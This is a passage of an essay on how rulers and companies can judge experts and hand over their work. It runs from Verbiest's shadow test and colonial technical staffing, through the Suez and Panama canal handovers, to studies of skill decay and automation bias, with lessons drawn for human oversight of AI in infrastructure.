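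A test on a single eclipse can also favor the worse method by chance. If the better of two methods gives the closer prediction seven times in ten, a test on one eclipse favors the worse method three times in ten, and a test on three eclipses still does so about two times in ten. Testing on nine eclipses lowers the risk to about one in ten, but solar eclipses visible from one city are usually years apart, and a ruler may not want to wait a couple of decades.

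### The Calendar Case

When the Manchus took Beijing in 1644 and founded the Qing dynasty, they put the Jesuit Adam Schall in charge of the Bureau. He quarrelled with the Muslim astronomers and in 1657 got their section closed, which removed the Bureau's only permanent source of second opinions.

The next year an infant son of the emperor died of smallpox. Two officials mistranslated the time chosen for the funeral from Chinese into Manchu, so it took place at an unlucky hour. In 1659 Yang Guangxian, a scholar with no official post, attacked the Jesuits in writing and warned that the mistake could threaten the imperial family, but Schall was in favour with the emperor and nothing came of it. Then the infant's mother died, and in 1661 the emperor died of smallpox. Yang blamed Schall's Bureau for both deaths. In 1664, while four regents governed for a child emperor, Yang accused the Jesuits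 of sedition, and this time he got a hearing. Jami reports the historian Huang Yi-Long's view that the burial did more to ruin Schall than European astronomy or Christianity did.

The proposed sentence for Schall and seven colleagues was death by dismemberment. An earthquake struck the day after the regents received the proposal, and they ordered a review, perhaps partly because of it. They spared Schall but had five Christian astronomers beheaded. Yang took over the Bureau against his will, and Wu Mingxuan, the former head of the Muslim Section, took over the calendar and went back to older methods. The ministry had already changed the calendar's title page from "according to the new Western method", its wording since 1645, to "approved after submission to the emperor". Readers could no longer tell from the title page which method was at fault if the calendar was wrong.

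In 1668 Wu reported several mistakes in the calendar he had just issued for the following year. The Kangxi emperor, who was about fourteen and trying to take power from his regents, turned to the Jesuits. Ferdinand Verbiest, Schall's former assistant, had kept up his astronomy during years of house detention, and he pointed out more mistakes. Kangxi needed a way to decide between the two men, so Verbiest offered to predict the length of a shadow at noon on three consecutive days and have officials check.

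The test used a gnomon, an upright rod of known height:

shadow = height of rod ÷ tan(height of the sun above the horizon, in degrees)

The sun's height at noon depends on the place and the day of the year, so anyone who wants to predict the length of a noon shadow has to know where the sun is in its yearly path. In an invented example, a 2-metre rod casts a shadow of 3.93 metres when the sun is 27 degrees above the horizon, and about 8 centimetres less at 27.5 degrees. A minister who knows no trigonometry can therefore detect a half-degree error in the astronomy by measuring the shadow.

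Verbiest's predictions were correct, and after further tests an arbitration committee recommended him. Kangxi then told the committee to explain why he should reverse a decision the court had made only four years before. The committee asked Bureau officials who had been promoted under Yang, and they sided with Verbiest on the astronomy. Their testimony probably deserved more weight than the shadow tests, since they knew the subject and had no obvious reason to favour him. In 1669 Verbiest took over Wu's post. Two months later Kangxi arrested Oboi, the most powerful regent, so the contest had also served him politically.

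### What the shadow could not tell the emperor

The shadow test worked because Verbiest had to commit to a number beforehand, the result was known the same day, and neither side could influence it. Judging the result also took less expertise than assaying coins, which requires a skilled goldsmith.

But Verbiest had chosen the test himself, and presumably expected to pass it. Passing three days in a row is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a method that predicts the sun's position correctly one day will almost certainly do so the next. Repeating the test guards against measurement errors more than errors in the theory. A noon shadow also gives no information about the moon, on which both eclipses and the start of each month depend.

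Some of the Bureau's advice, such as whether a burial hour was lucky, could not be tested. Yang had warned of danger to the imperial family, and he seemed to have been right when the child's mother and then the emperor died. He gave his warning beforehand, as Verbiest later did with his predictions of shadows. But almost any death in the family would have seemed to confirm Yang's warning, and there was no day on which it would plainly have failed.

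An infrastructure regulator could use Verbiest's method. Grid companies forecast the next day's demand and line flows, and meter readings soon show how accurate the forecasts were. The regulator could choose a hundred days, including some stormy ones, collect forecasts for them from both an AI system and an older method, and publish all the results. It could judge the forecasts without being able to make equally good ones, which helps where an AI system outperforms the people who check it. The comparison wouldn't cover plans for surviving a failure, which ordinary days don't test.

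A contest between experts also requires a rival expert, and Kangxi had one only because Verbiest had kept working while detained. After 1669, missionaries held the post of official astronomer for more than a century, so the contest replaced one small group of experts with another.

Kangxi seems to have felt that watching the shadow measurements was not enough. He later recalled that Chinese officials and Westerners at the Bureau had accused each other so fiercely that someone might have been executed, while none of the ministers who came to watch understood what the astronomers were doing. He concluded that someone without knowledge could not judge who was right, so he set out to learn mathematics. (He misremembered the contestant as Schall instead of Verbiest, and he was proud of his learning, which gave him reason to tell the story this way.) The ministers could see where the shadow fell,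 but they could not have told him why Wu's calendar had gone wrong or whether Verbiest's would go wrong later.

In a review of Jami's book *The Emperor's New Mathematics*, Heeffer calls Kangxi a devoted student and credits him with compiling one of the largest mathematical works ever printed in imperial China. Kangxi said that the subject had been very hard for him, but that learners now found it easy because books explained the methods clearly.

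## How colonial administrations kept technical posts from local people

Kangxi could learn mathematics because he was the emperor and the Jesuits at his court had good reason to teach him. People under colonial rule could seldom choose to learn technical subjects. The administrators who held the technical knowledge also controlled much of the schooling and decided who got the jobs, so they could keep local people out of technical posts without guild oaths or secret books. Much of what a railway engineer knew was in print, but people who had to leave school at twelve could make little use of the textbooks.

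Colonial administrations capped most schooling at a low level, reserved senior technical posts for Europeans and trained nobody to take over from them. These policies reinforced each other. Officials could say they were only appointing the best candidates because no local person had the qualifications, and there seemed little point in training local people for senior posts that Europeans always held.

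### Railways and engineers in British India

British engineers planned and directed the building of India's railways, which began in the 1850s. *Techno-Engineering Education and the Railways in Colonial India* (Mandal, 2016), drawing on Daniel Headrick's *The Tentacles of Progress* (1988), describes the engineering college that the British founded at Roorkee, in northern India, in 1847. Its engineering class took Europeans living in India and a few Indians. Below that, a class for "upper subordinates" trained British soldiers as overseers of public works, and a class for "lower subordinates" trained Indians as surveyors.

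Of the 336 students who completed the upper subordinate class between 1849 and 1865, four were Indian, all from 1862. James Thomason, the provincial governor who had proposed the college, drew up a scheme to examine Indians and employ them as junior engineers, but the governor-general cancelled it. In 1853 the House of Commons heard that the rule in India would be "native agency and European Superintendence".

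This was expensive, because European locomotive drivers in India earned three or four times what drivers earned in England, and about ten times as much as Indian drivers. Juland Danvers, the government director of Indian railways, wrote in 1877 that it would take time to qualify Indians for a job that needed "coolness, courage, and decision", though he admitted that some had already shown they could do it. But according to an article in The Wire, an Indian news site, Indians were driving trains in Madras as early as the 1860s, because they were cheaper to employ.

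British engineers weren't always well trained. When the colleges in India couldn't supply enough engineers after the rebellion of 1857, the government recruited young men in Britain and sent them to Roorkee to finish their education. These recruits disappointed their employers. George Chesney, an official of the public works department, complained that such men had paid to sit in an engineer's office and "pick up such crumbs of knowledge as fall in his way". The government then opened a college for the Indian service at Cooper's Hill, outside London, which was arguably the first engineering school in Britain, according to *Imperial engineers* (2022). It produced 1,623 graduates, of whom 1,010 served in India.

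Colonial administrations eventually let some Indians into engineering because of cost. In Bombay, technical education began as a way to produce cheap subordinates, but from the late 1860s Indians could become full civil engineers, according to *Raising up a Class of Subordinates for the Superintendence of Public Works* (2026). Roorkee also admitted more Indians. Between 1876 and 1895 they made up 72 of its 211 engineering students, and an Indian came top of the list nine times. The Indians admitted were probably a more select group than the Europeans, but their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Indians couldn't master engineering.

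In 1913 the *Railway Gazette* said that attempts to train Indians as competent engineers had largely failed, partly because they lacked the ability to act in an emergency. People mostly gain that ability by being in charge when something goes wrong, and the railways had seldom put Indians in charge. Control-room staff who spend years carrying out an AI system's recommendations could miss the same experience, and their employer could draw the same wrong conclusion about their ability.

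British officials, in turn, depended on local interpreters. An official who couldn't read a petition or follow a witness had to trust his interpreter. In 1800 the British founded Fort William College in Calcutta to teach their officers Indian languages and customs. This training could help even an officer who was less fluent than his interpreter, because the interpreter had a reason to be careful if the officer could catch an occasional bad translation.

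### The Belgian Congo in 1960

After the Second World War, the people who shaped Belgium's colonial policy expected the Congo to become independent in 1985, but they agreed to independence at a conference in Brussels in January 1960, and it came on 30 June. According to AfricaMuseum, Belgium's museum of central Africa, the Congolese delegates proposed that Belgian civil servants who remained should take Congolese nationality and serve as advisers and technicians.

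Very few Congolese could have replaced them. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, Congolese made up no more than 5 percent of pupils in high schools that followed the Belgian curriculum. Lovanium, the colony's first university, opened in 1954 with 33 students, 11 of them Congolese. In 1960, only one in a thousand Congolese pupils and students was in higher education.

*Congo's Independence Struggle Viewed Fifty Years Later* confirms that there were no Congolese doctors, lawyers or engineers at independence. It treats the figure of sixteen university graduates given in many accounts as very misleading, because that figure leaves out thousands of people who had studied in Catholic seminaries, including more than five hundred priests. This correction is fair, and a former seminarian might well have learned to run a ministry, but a seminary education gave little preparation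 for technical work such as repairing a telephone exchange.

Leloup (2015) shows that no African could rise above sergeant-major in the army from 1900 until independence, so it had no Congolese officers. The website Global Black History reports that 3 Congolese and 4,872 Belgians held posts in the top three grades of the civil service in 1959. Those exact numbers need better support, but the United Nations report on its first year of civilian work in the Congo also described a virtual Belgian monopoly of skilled posts.

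Soldiers mutinied shortly after independence and some attacked Europeans. Belgium sent in troops, which spread more fear, and thousands of Belgians fled. The UN's figures show how quickly the services emptied:

| Foreign staff | Before independence | Remaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Senior postal officials | 175 | 1 |
| Telecommunications technicians | about 328 | 24 |
| Meteorology specialists | 61 | 18 |
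| Doctors | about 760 | about 200 |

Rajeshwar Dayal, the UN's special representative, described the results that September in *First Progress Report to the Secretary-General from His Special Representative* (Dayal, 1960). He reported that courts had collapsed and almost all surface transport had stopped for a time. Only the three airports with UN staff could handle flights adequately. So little weather information was reaching the capital that the head of the meteorological mission arranged for a helicopter to fetch maps every day from Brazzaville, across the river.

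UN agencies filled the gaps with their own people. World Health Organization staff arrived within two days to keep water and sanitation services running. By the end of August, the International Telecommunication Union had about 33 technicians in the country repairing exchanges and transmitters. Other teams reopened the port of Matadi and kept dredging and ship piloting going there. Clerks and book-keepers in the ministries suddenly became directors.

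Dayal wrote that some sectors still looked reasonably normal, but only because they were running on the momentum of earlier days. His warning applies to any infrastructure whose experts have left. A telephone exchange keeps working after its engineer leaves, perhaps for Brussels, until something breaks that only the engineer knew how to fix.

Training Congolese replacements took much longer than flying in foreigners. The UN found that the Belgians had "apparently made no provision to train Congolese technicians" and had used Congolese staff as telephone and telegraph operators, whose routine work required no technical knowledge. These operators had worked beside the equipment for years but lacked the schooling to follow a technical course, so the UN had to plan to provide that schooling first.

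The shortage was worse in medicine, where Lovanium would have needed nearly a century to supply enough doctors at its current rate of admission. If "enough" meant the 760 or so who had worked in the Congo before, that implies about eight new doctors a year, without allowing for any who retired. The colony had trained Congolese medical assistants, who had three or four years of secondary school and six years of medical study but couldn't become doctors. The UN found a faster way to supply doctors by having more than sixty of these assistants complete their medical training in France, which took another three or four years.

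By June 1961, about a thousand Congolese had enrolled in UN courses in the country and about ninety had gone abroad. The UN, reporting on its own work, called this a small beginning. Most of the foreign emergency staff, or their successors, were still in their posts.

Services also failed for reasons other than a lack of training. The number of weather observers fell from 280 to 129 partly because Congolese observers had fled ethnic violence. People had wrecked or removed equipment, and Katanga, the richest province, had broken away. Dayal thought that the shortage of trained Congolese would have caused a serious crisis even in calmer conditions, and that the complete failure to organise a handover made it worse. That seems right, though nobody can say how bad the crisis would have been after a peaceful departure.

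### The pilots who left Suez

Four years earlier, a similar prediction of collapse had proved false. In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, which a French company had run. Every ship needed a pilot to guide it through the canal's 103 miles of narrow water, and most pilots were foreigners. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the old company tried to wreck Egypt's operation by enticing the pilots to quit.

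At midnight on Friday 14 September, 93 pilots walked out. Time's *Nasser Reacts* counted 65 remaining pilots, only 33 of whom had experience of the canal. The next morning, a convoy of 13 ships left Port Said with Egyptian pilots. Another convoy of 29 ships, the largest in months, came up from the Red Sea and arrived on schedule.

A week later, the canal was back to three convoys a day. Time's *Under New Management* reports 2,432 ships in the eight weeks since nationalisation, including 301 since the walkout. The first seven weeks therefore averaged about 304 ships a week, so losing well over half the pilots had barely changed the number of ships. Traffic may have been lighter than usual throughout, since some French and British ships were going round Africa. A newsreel script from that month, in the archive of Learning on Screen, mentions "reduced traffic".

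Time's correspondent made the trip on the *Coraggio*, an Italian supertanker full of explosive gas, with inches of water under its propellers. The pilot, Ibrahim el Shiaty, had worked on the canal for ten years and was one of only seven pilots still available whom the old company would have let handle a ship that large. It was his third full trip in five days. "It's really killing, this work," he said. The trip took ten hours, and the ship's captain had not made a faster one in thirty years.

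A week without accidents on the canal proves little about safety, and the same is true of a short trial of an AI controller. If the risk had been one serious accident in every 300 transits, a figure invented for illustration, there would still have been a better than one in three chance of all 301 ships getting through safely. The weather on the first day was perfect, and the pilots couldn't have kept up those hours for long. War closed the canal that autumn and cut the experiment short, but by June 1957 British ships were using it again without the British pilots. In May 1958 an MP reminded the Commons of the claim that nobody could run the canal without them, and said that more ships were now going through than before. The minister who replied did not dispute this, according to Hansard (1958), the record of parliamentary debates.

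The claim was wrong, and the company that encouraged it wanted its canal back. The company had also set the grades by which everyone judged the pilots, and only three Egyptians had reached the first class. A pilot's grade showed which ships he was allowed to take, and he might have been able to take larger ones. The foreign pilots were also easier to replace than they looked, because experienced seamen from elsewhere needed to learn only the route. Fifteen came from Russia and four from Yugoslavia. A former pilot from Germany's Kiel Canal stood beside Shiaty on the *Coraggio*, taking notes. Another sixty Egyptians were due to start after a month's training.

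People on both sides could have known most of this in August 1956, but not how much it would matter. Western governments planned an association of canal users partly on the assumption that Egypt would need help. *Suez Crisis (1956–1957)* recounts that the plan failed because Egypt had already replaced the pilots. Even an Egyptian official who was sure of his men couldn't prove they could run the canal until the previous pilots had left.

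An AI supplier that tells a water company it can no longer manage without the supplier's system is in much the same position as the canal company. The supplier may be right, but it benefits from being believed, and the staff who could disprove the claim don't get a chance to try. The water company's managers may make the opposite mistake and assume they can do without the system. Foreign technicians were indispensable in the Congo, and the country found this out by losing nearly all of them at once. It would be safer to test such claims on one part of the service at a time, while the experts are still available.

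### Twenty-two years to hand over the Panama Canal

The United States and Panama signed a treaty on 7 September 1977 under which Panama would take control of the canal at noon on 31 December 1999. From October 1979 an American agency, the Panama Canal Commission, ran the canal with an American administrator and a Panamanian deputy, Fernando Manfredo.

Panama took over the easier services early. By 1980 private operators there were running the canal zone's theatre, restaurant and bowling alley, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditors. American police and courts in the zone continued for thirty months and then closed. Manfredo ran the Commission as acting administrator for most of 1990, and that September another Panamanian, Gilberto Guardia, took the job permanently. Panamanians therefore headed the canal's administration for more than nine years while the United States was still responsible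 for the canal.

The Commission gave Panamanians preference in hiring, so their share of the workforce would gradually rise as other employees retired. It also created a new route into piloting, the hardest job. Nine Panamanians joined its Pilot Understudy Program in July 1983 and became pilots in training in March 1985. After twenty months they still weren't pilots, whereas Egypt had allowed a month for training. The understudies presumably started with less experience at sea, and Egypt was in a hurry, but the contrast still suggests that Panama's programme was slower than necessary or that Egypt's was riskier than it looked.

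An apprentice scheme dating from the Panama Canal's construction trained more than 1,300 craftsmen between 1979 and 2001, according to the Panama Canal Authority (2001). Every employee also had to attend a course on settling disputes before the transfer, as Mediation History's *Panama and FMCS* recounts. The canal's managers were spending $1 billion to keep it competitive, as MarineLink's *Panama Canal To Be Run As Business After Handover* (1999) reported two months before the handover, so Panama didn't inherit a worn-out asset.

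Alberto Alemán Zubieta, who had run the American commission since 1996, stayed in charge when the Panamanian authority replaced it. Employees had received their job offers from the new authority six months before the handover.

The canal kept working. AJOT's *The 20th Anniversary of the Panama Canal Transfer* (2019) describes its change from a utility that only broke even to a profitable business with better service. An anniversary article is bound to be flattering, and profit doesn't measure accidents or delays, but the canal plainly didn't collapse as the Congo did. It is harder to say how much of the 22 years the two countries needed, because they never tried a shorter handover, and the length depended as much on American politics as on how long it takes to train a pilot.

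### What the successors had to work with

The three handovers differed in how long local people had to prepare, how much responsibility they had already held, and what offices and records they inherited.

| | Congo, 1960 | Suez, 1956 | Panama, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Five months | Seven weeks from nationalisation to the walkout | 22 years |
| Earlier responsibility | Almost none in senior technical work | Egyptians already piloted ships, three with the top grade | A Panamanian deputy from 1979 and administrator from 1990 |
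| Offices and records | Statistical offices empty, little news from the provinces | Egypt occupied the company's Cairo offices | The organisation carried on under a new name |

Egypt had less warning than the Congo and did far better, so the length of the warning can't have mattered most. Egypt needed people for one well-defined job and recruited people who were already seamen, while the Congo needed people for everything at once, and many of the candidates first needed the secondary education that the colony hadn't given them. A company can teach a trained engineer to run a particular plant in months. If it has no trained engineers, it has to wait for schools to produce them or hire them from a competitor, if the competitor still has any.

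Earlier responsibility probably mattered more than courses. Shiaty had taken ships through the canal for ten years before anyone depended on him to do it without the company. The Congolese telephone operators may have had as many years of service, but the Belgians had kept the repairs for themselves throughout. To judge whether staff could take over from an AI system, it would therefore be better to count how often they have made the decisions it now makes than how many years they have been employed.

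A lack of records also slowed work in the Congo. UN engineers who wanted to start public works for the unemployed found that provincial officials didn't know which projects had stopped. Nobody had a reliable list of abandoned plantations. The UN had no regular reports of where people were hungry, so when it sent out emergency food it relied on information from soldiers, Red Cross teams and anyone else who had travelled through the area.

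## How skill fades when automation does the work

Automation can unintentionally leave staff as dependent as the Congo's telephone operators were, even staff who once did the whole job by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in a five-page paper about process plants, such as chemical works. Researchers who study the oversight of AI still start from her paper.

### Bainbridge's argument

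*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that a control-system designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. They also have to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. The timing of these adjustments gets worse without practice, so someone who has watched a screen for years may handle the plant like a beginner. People also tend to take over after something has gone wrong, when the plant needs a better operator than usual. An operator who is out of practice then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from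 their own corrections.

Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once done the work manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

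Automation can quickly take away most of a crew's practice. In a hypothetical plant with 200 upsets a year and five crews, each crew handles one about every nine days. If automation takes over the 195 easiest, each crew handles an average of one a year, from among the five hardest.

Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happened for more than about half an hour. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also have to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and Swissgrid's operators face a similar one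 with their autopilot.

She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training. The paper contains no measurements of her own. She based her argument on other people's experiments and on what psychologists knew about memory, so it matters whether later studies support it.

### Four different problems

An operator who fails to rescue a plant may have lost any of several things, and practice cures only some of them.

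| Process | What the person loses | What a test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of manual skill | Smooth, well-timed control by hand | Clumsy control, even when the person knows what to do |
| Decay of judgement | The ability to diagnose faults and plan the next step | Wrong answers, even with time to think |
| Loss of awareness | Knowledge of what the system is doing right now | Poor decisions at first, better ones after catching up |
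| Automation bias | The habit of checking the system's output against other evidence | Good decisions alone, worse ones with the system's advice |

Operators lose skills over weeks or years, but they can lose track of the system's current state within one quiet shift. Even a well-practiced operator can enter an emergency without knowing which pump is out of service. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, can also affect operators whose skills are intact.

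### How fast unused skills decay

Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and McNelly published the best-known summary of skill decay in 1998. It was a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and it drew on 53 articles. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, sets out its results. People tested within a day of training had lost almost nothing. Those who had gone more than a year without using the skill had lost about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations. (After a loss of one standard deviation, a person of average skill would be worse than about 84 percent of people fresh from training.)

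The figures in between are erratic. The loss was about 1.5 standard deviations after one to two weeks but only 0.65 after one to three months. No single skill could fade that way, but the studies covered different tasks. About half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year.

Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, but kept only skills with a physical component. The loss in accuracy within a week was then 0.13 standard deviations instead of about 1.0, while the loss after six months or more was still large. He then added the research published since. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), apparently the journal version of this work, covers 457 reports. It reports a loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People who stopped using a skill lost half of their gains from training after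 about six and a half months when tested on accuracy, and after about 13 months when tested on speed.

Wang's 2010 dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, fits this less well. It pooled 111 results on workplace-relevant training and found a smaller average loss, of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. None of its gaps exceeded 180 days, so it may have missed the largest losses. Still, the monthly rates look more exact than the evidence behind them, since only 29 of the 493 gaps in Tatel's collection were longer than six months.

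These studies also mostly tested people who had learned a task for the study or in training, and then stopped or nearly stopped doing it. A control-room operator may have had 20 years of practice before the automation arrived, and still sees the plant every day. That should slow the loss of skill, though the pooled figures don't show by how much.

Complex decisions have been studied less than simple tasks. *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* (Arthur, Day and colleagues, 2007) describes a study in which 192 people trained for about 17 hours on a simulation of naval command, then spent eight weeks away from it. People who had spread out their training retained more than those who had crammed. Some participants watched recordings of good and bad play during the eight weeks, which helped them adapt to new demands afterwards despite having no hands-on practice. Following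 a system attentively may therefore preserve some judgement.

### Pilots who could still fly but lost their place

Airline pilots make a better comparison with control-room staff, since they are experienced and supervise automation for a living. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator and took away their automation piece by piece. Only two ever practised with all the steering aids off.

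Casner and colleagues found that the pilots' manual flying skills held up well, with some rust but few serious errors. On the way in to the airport, without the autopilot or the display that shows a pilot how to steer, the pilots strayed significantly from the assigned course once in 48 chances and from the assigned altitude five times in 48. With the autopilot on, they never strayed significantly from the course and did so from the altitude once. Speed control suffered more during the rush of an abandoned landing.

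Navigation went much worse, and only one of the 16 pilots made no errors. They had to find their way by radio beacon instead of following the flight computer, and none of them ever practised this. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to break off the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

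Casner and colleagues also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings without telling the pilots, and then made instruments malfunction. When every airspeed reading was false, all 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong. Fifteen still followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off four times or more. Pilots who had practised puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

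Sixteen volunteers are a small sample, and nobody had tested them before they started using automation. An aircraft with no reliable airspeed reading is also hard for anyone to fly, so some of these pilots might have failed the test at the start of their careers. But an earlier experiment, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), did have a baseline. It trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. These pilots too could still control the aircraft, but their memory for procedures and their handling of abnormal situations had become significantly worse.

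A thoroughly learned physical skill seems to survive long neglect. Diagnosis and planning, which make up most of a grid operator's work, are more fragile. This difference modifies Bainbridge's argument, which gave manual skill and knowledge about equal weight.

### Losing track of the system

Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator's mental picture consists more of predictions and half-made decisions than of raw readings. It takes time to build, so an operator who has to take over suddenly from automation starts without it.

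Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. Suppose a tank springs a leak. The controller opens the inlet valve slightly to hold the level, and keeps opening it further as the leak grows. The level on the display stays normal until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. An operator working the valve by hand would have noticed that the tank kept needing more water.

Casner and colleagues measured attention by asking their pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot and other aids on, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent without them. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and took longer to sort out the false airspeed. The correlation between mind wandering and stall warnings was 0.76, which is very high, but in a sample of 16 a few people can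 change the result considerably. The cause is also unclear. Pilots may lose skill because they stop following the automation, or some people may be more distractible and fly worse with or without it.

Automation doesn't always reduce awareness. Bainbridge described experiments in which people did better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit. In another experiment, pilots reported planning more deeply during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think. A system that keeps the voltage steady may likewise help an operator facing 40 alarms.

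### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most widely discussed recent evidence that AI itself can erode skill comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish centres installed AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before installation with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4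 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

If AI caused the whole difference, it led doctors to find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per thousand. But this was an observational study, and the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to work through their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

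The deskilling explanation is harder to accept as it stands because doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, below the 28.4 percent they had managed before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues think deskilling may have made AI look better in earlier trials by lowering the unaided rate it was compared with. The lower rate with AI could also mean that the second group of patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

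Three months also seems too short for someone to forget a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without the AI. If so, the change was in attention and might reverse faster than true forgetting. The study is weak support for any precise claim about lost skill, but it is a good reason to run the randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues call for.

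### Accepting what the system proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it against other evidence. It can start before the output appears. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast-cancer screening in which doctors detected less when they merely expected the computer to help.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this and the rest of Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and ask a person to approve some of them. After enough requests, people stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues warn that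 developers may then train the next model on careless approvals, but they did not measure this. Their position paper collects other people's findings, many of them about writing and programming.

Telling operators to distrust the machine wouldn't solve this. In one of Casner's tests, the pilot's altimeter was wrong and the automatic steering display was right. Three quarters of the pilots ignored the display and followed the bad altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. All five pilots who didn't look at a working altimeter elsewhere in the cockpit strayed from their assigned altitude. They needed a habit of comparing sources, whichever one they trusted.

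### Losses that nobody notices

The pilots and doctors lost some measurable performance. A company may have no way to measure a skill, and can then lose it entirely before anyone finds out. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm whose accountants had relied for years on software that automated part of their work. When the firm replaced it with a less automated system, the accountants could no longer do the job. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) describe what appears to be the same case, in which the software kept the accounts of fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment.

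Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. Because the software worked, people relied on it and grew complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped keeping up their own knowledge and checked the results less. As their understanding shrank, they had to rely on the software even more. Neither staff nor managers necessarily noticed this happening. One accountant said that with automation you don't start to "contemplate the deep origin of things".

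*What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial but felt that complacency had caught his team off guard. He may have been right on both counts. A case study of a single firm can't show how common such skill losses are, and this one attracted researchers because something had gone wrong. But it shows how a firm can go for years without a reason to check whether its staff can still do the work themselves. An infrastructure company could discover the same loss of skill when it changes supplier or loses a system to a cyberattack, and it would have less time to recover than an accounts department.

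People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI help improves performance on the task at hand while later performance without it stays flat or falls, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). The results vary a lot with how people use the help. Shen and Tamkin's randomised trial of programmers learning with AI (2026) is one such experiment. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the Polish study, because the groups differ only by chance at the start. But these experiments involve far fewer people than now use AI at work. Usage data from AI companies cover many more people, but they show how people apply skills they already have and reveal little about whether beginners are acquiring any. Current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, according to *Toward Measuring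 AI's Effects on Skill Formation*.

### How much of this applies to a control room

Bainbridge wrote about process plants, so her reasoning applies to a refinery or a waterworks with little adjustment. The measurements of skill loss are much harder to apply because they come from laboratory volunteers, pilots, endoscopists, accountants and programmers. Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) list chemical operators among the groups in which procedural skill has decayed without practice, sometimes within weeks, but that mention doesn't show how much skill operators in a modern control room would lose.

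The pilots are the closest match to grid operators, because both watch a reliable system for long periods and have to diagnose a rare fault quickly. Like the pilots, operators would probably stay familiar with the controls for longer than they could work out what has gone wrong. But TenneT's operators still choose among plans and arrange the switching themselves, which should preserve more judgement than watching an autopilot. Skill at the two-valve job at Yokkaichi seems more likely to fade, because the AI does that job entirely.

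The numbers from these studies shouldn't be applied to infrastructure operators. They don't show that a grid operator will lose half of a skill in six and a half months, or that a water company's staff will miss six more faults in every hundred. A company that wants to know how much skill its own operators lose could test them without the AI before installing it and again a year later. It can't postpone the first test, because once everyone relies on the system, there is no baseline left to measure.

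### When a lost skill no longer matters

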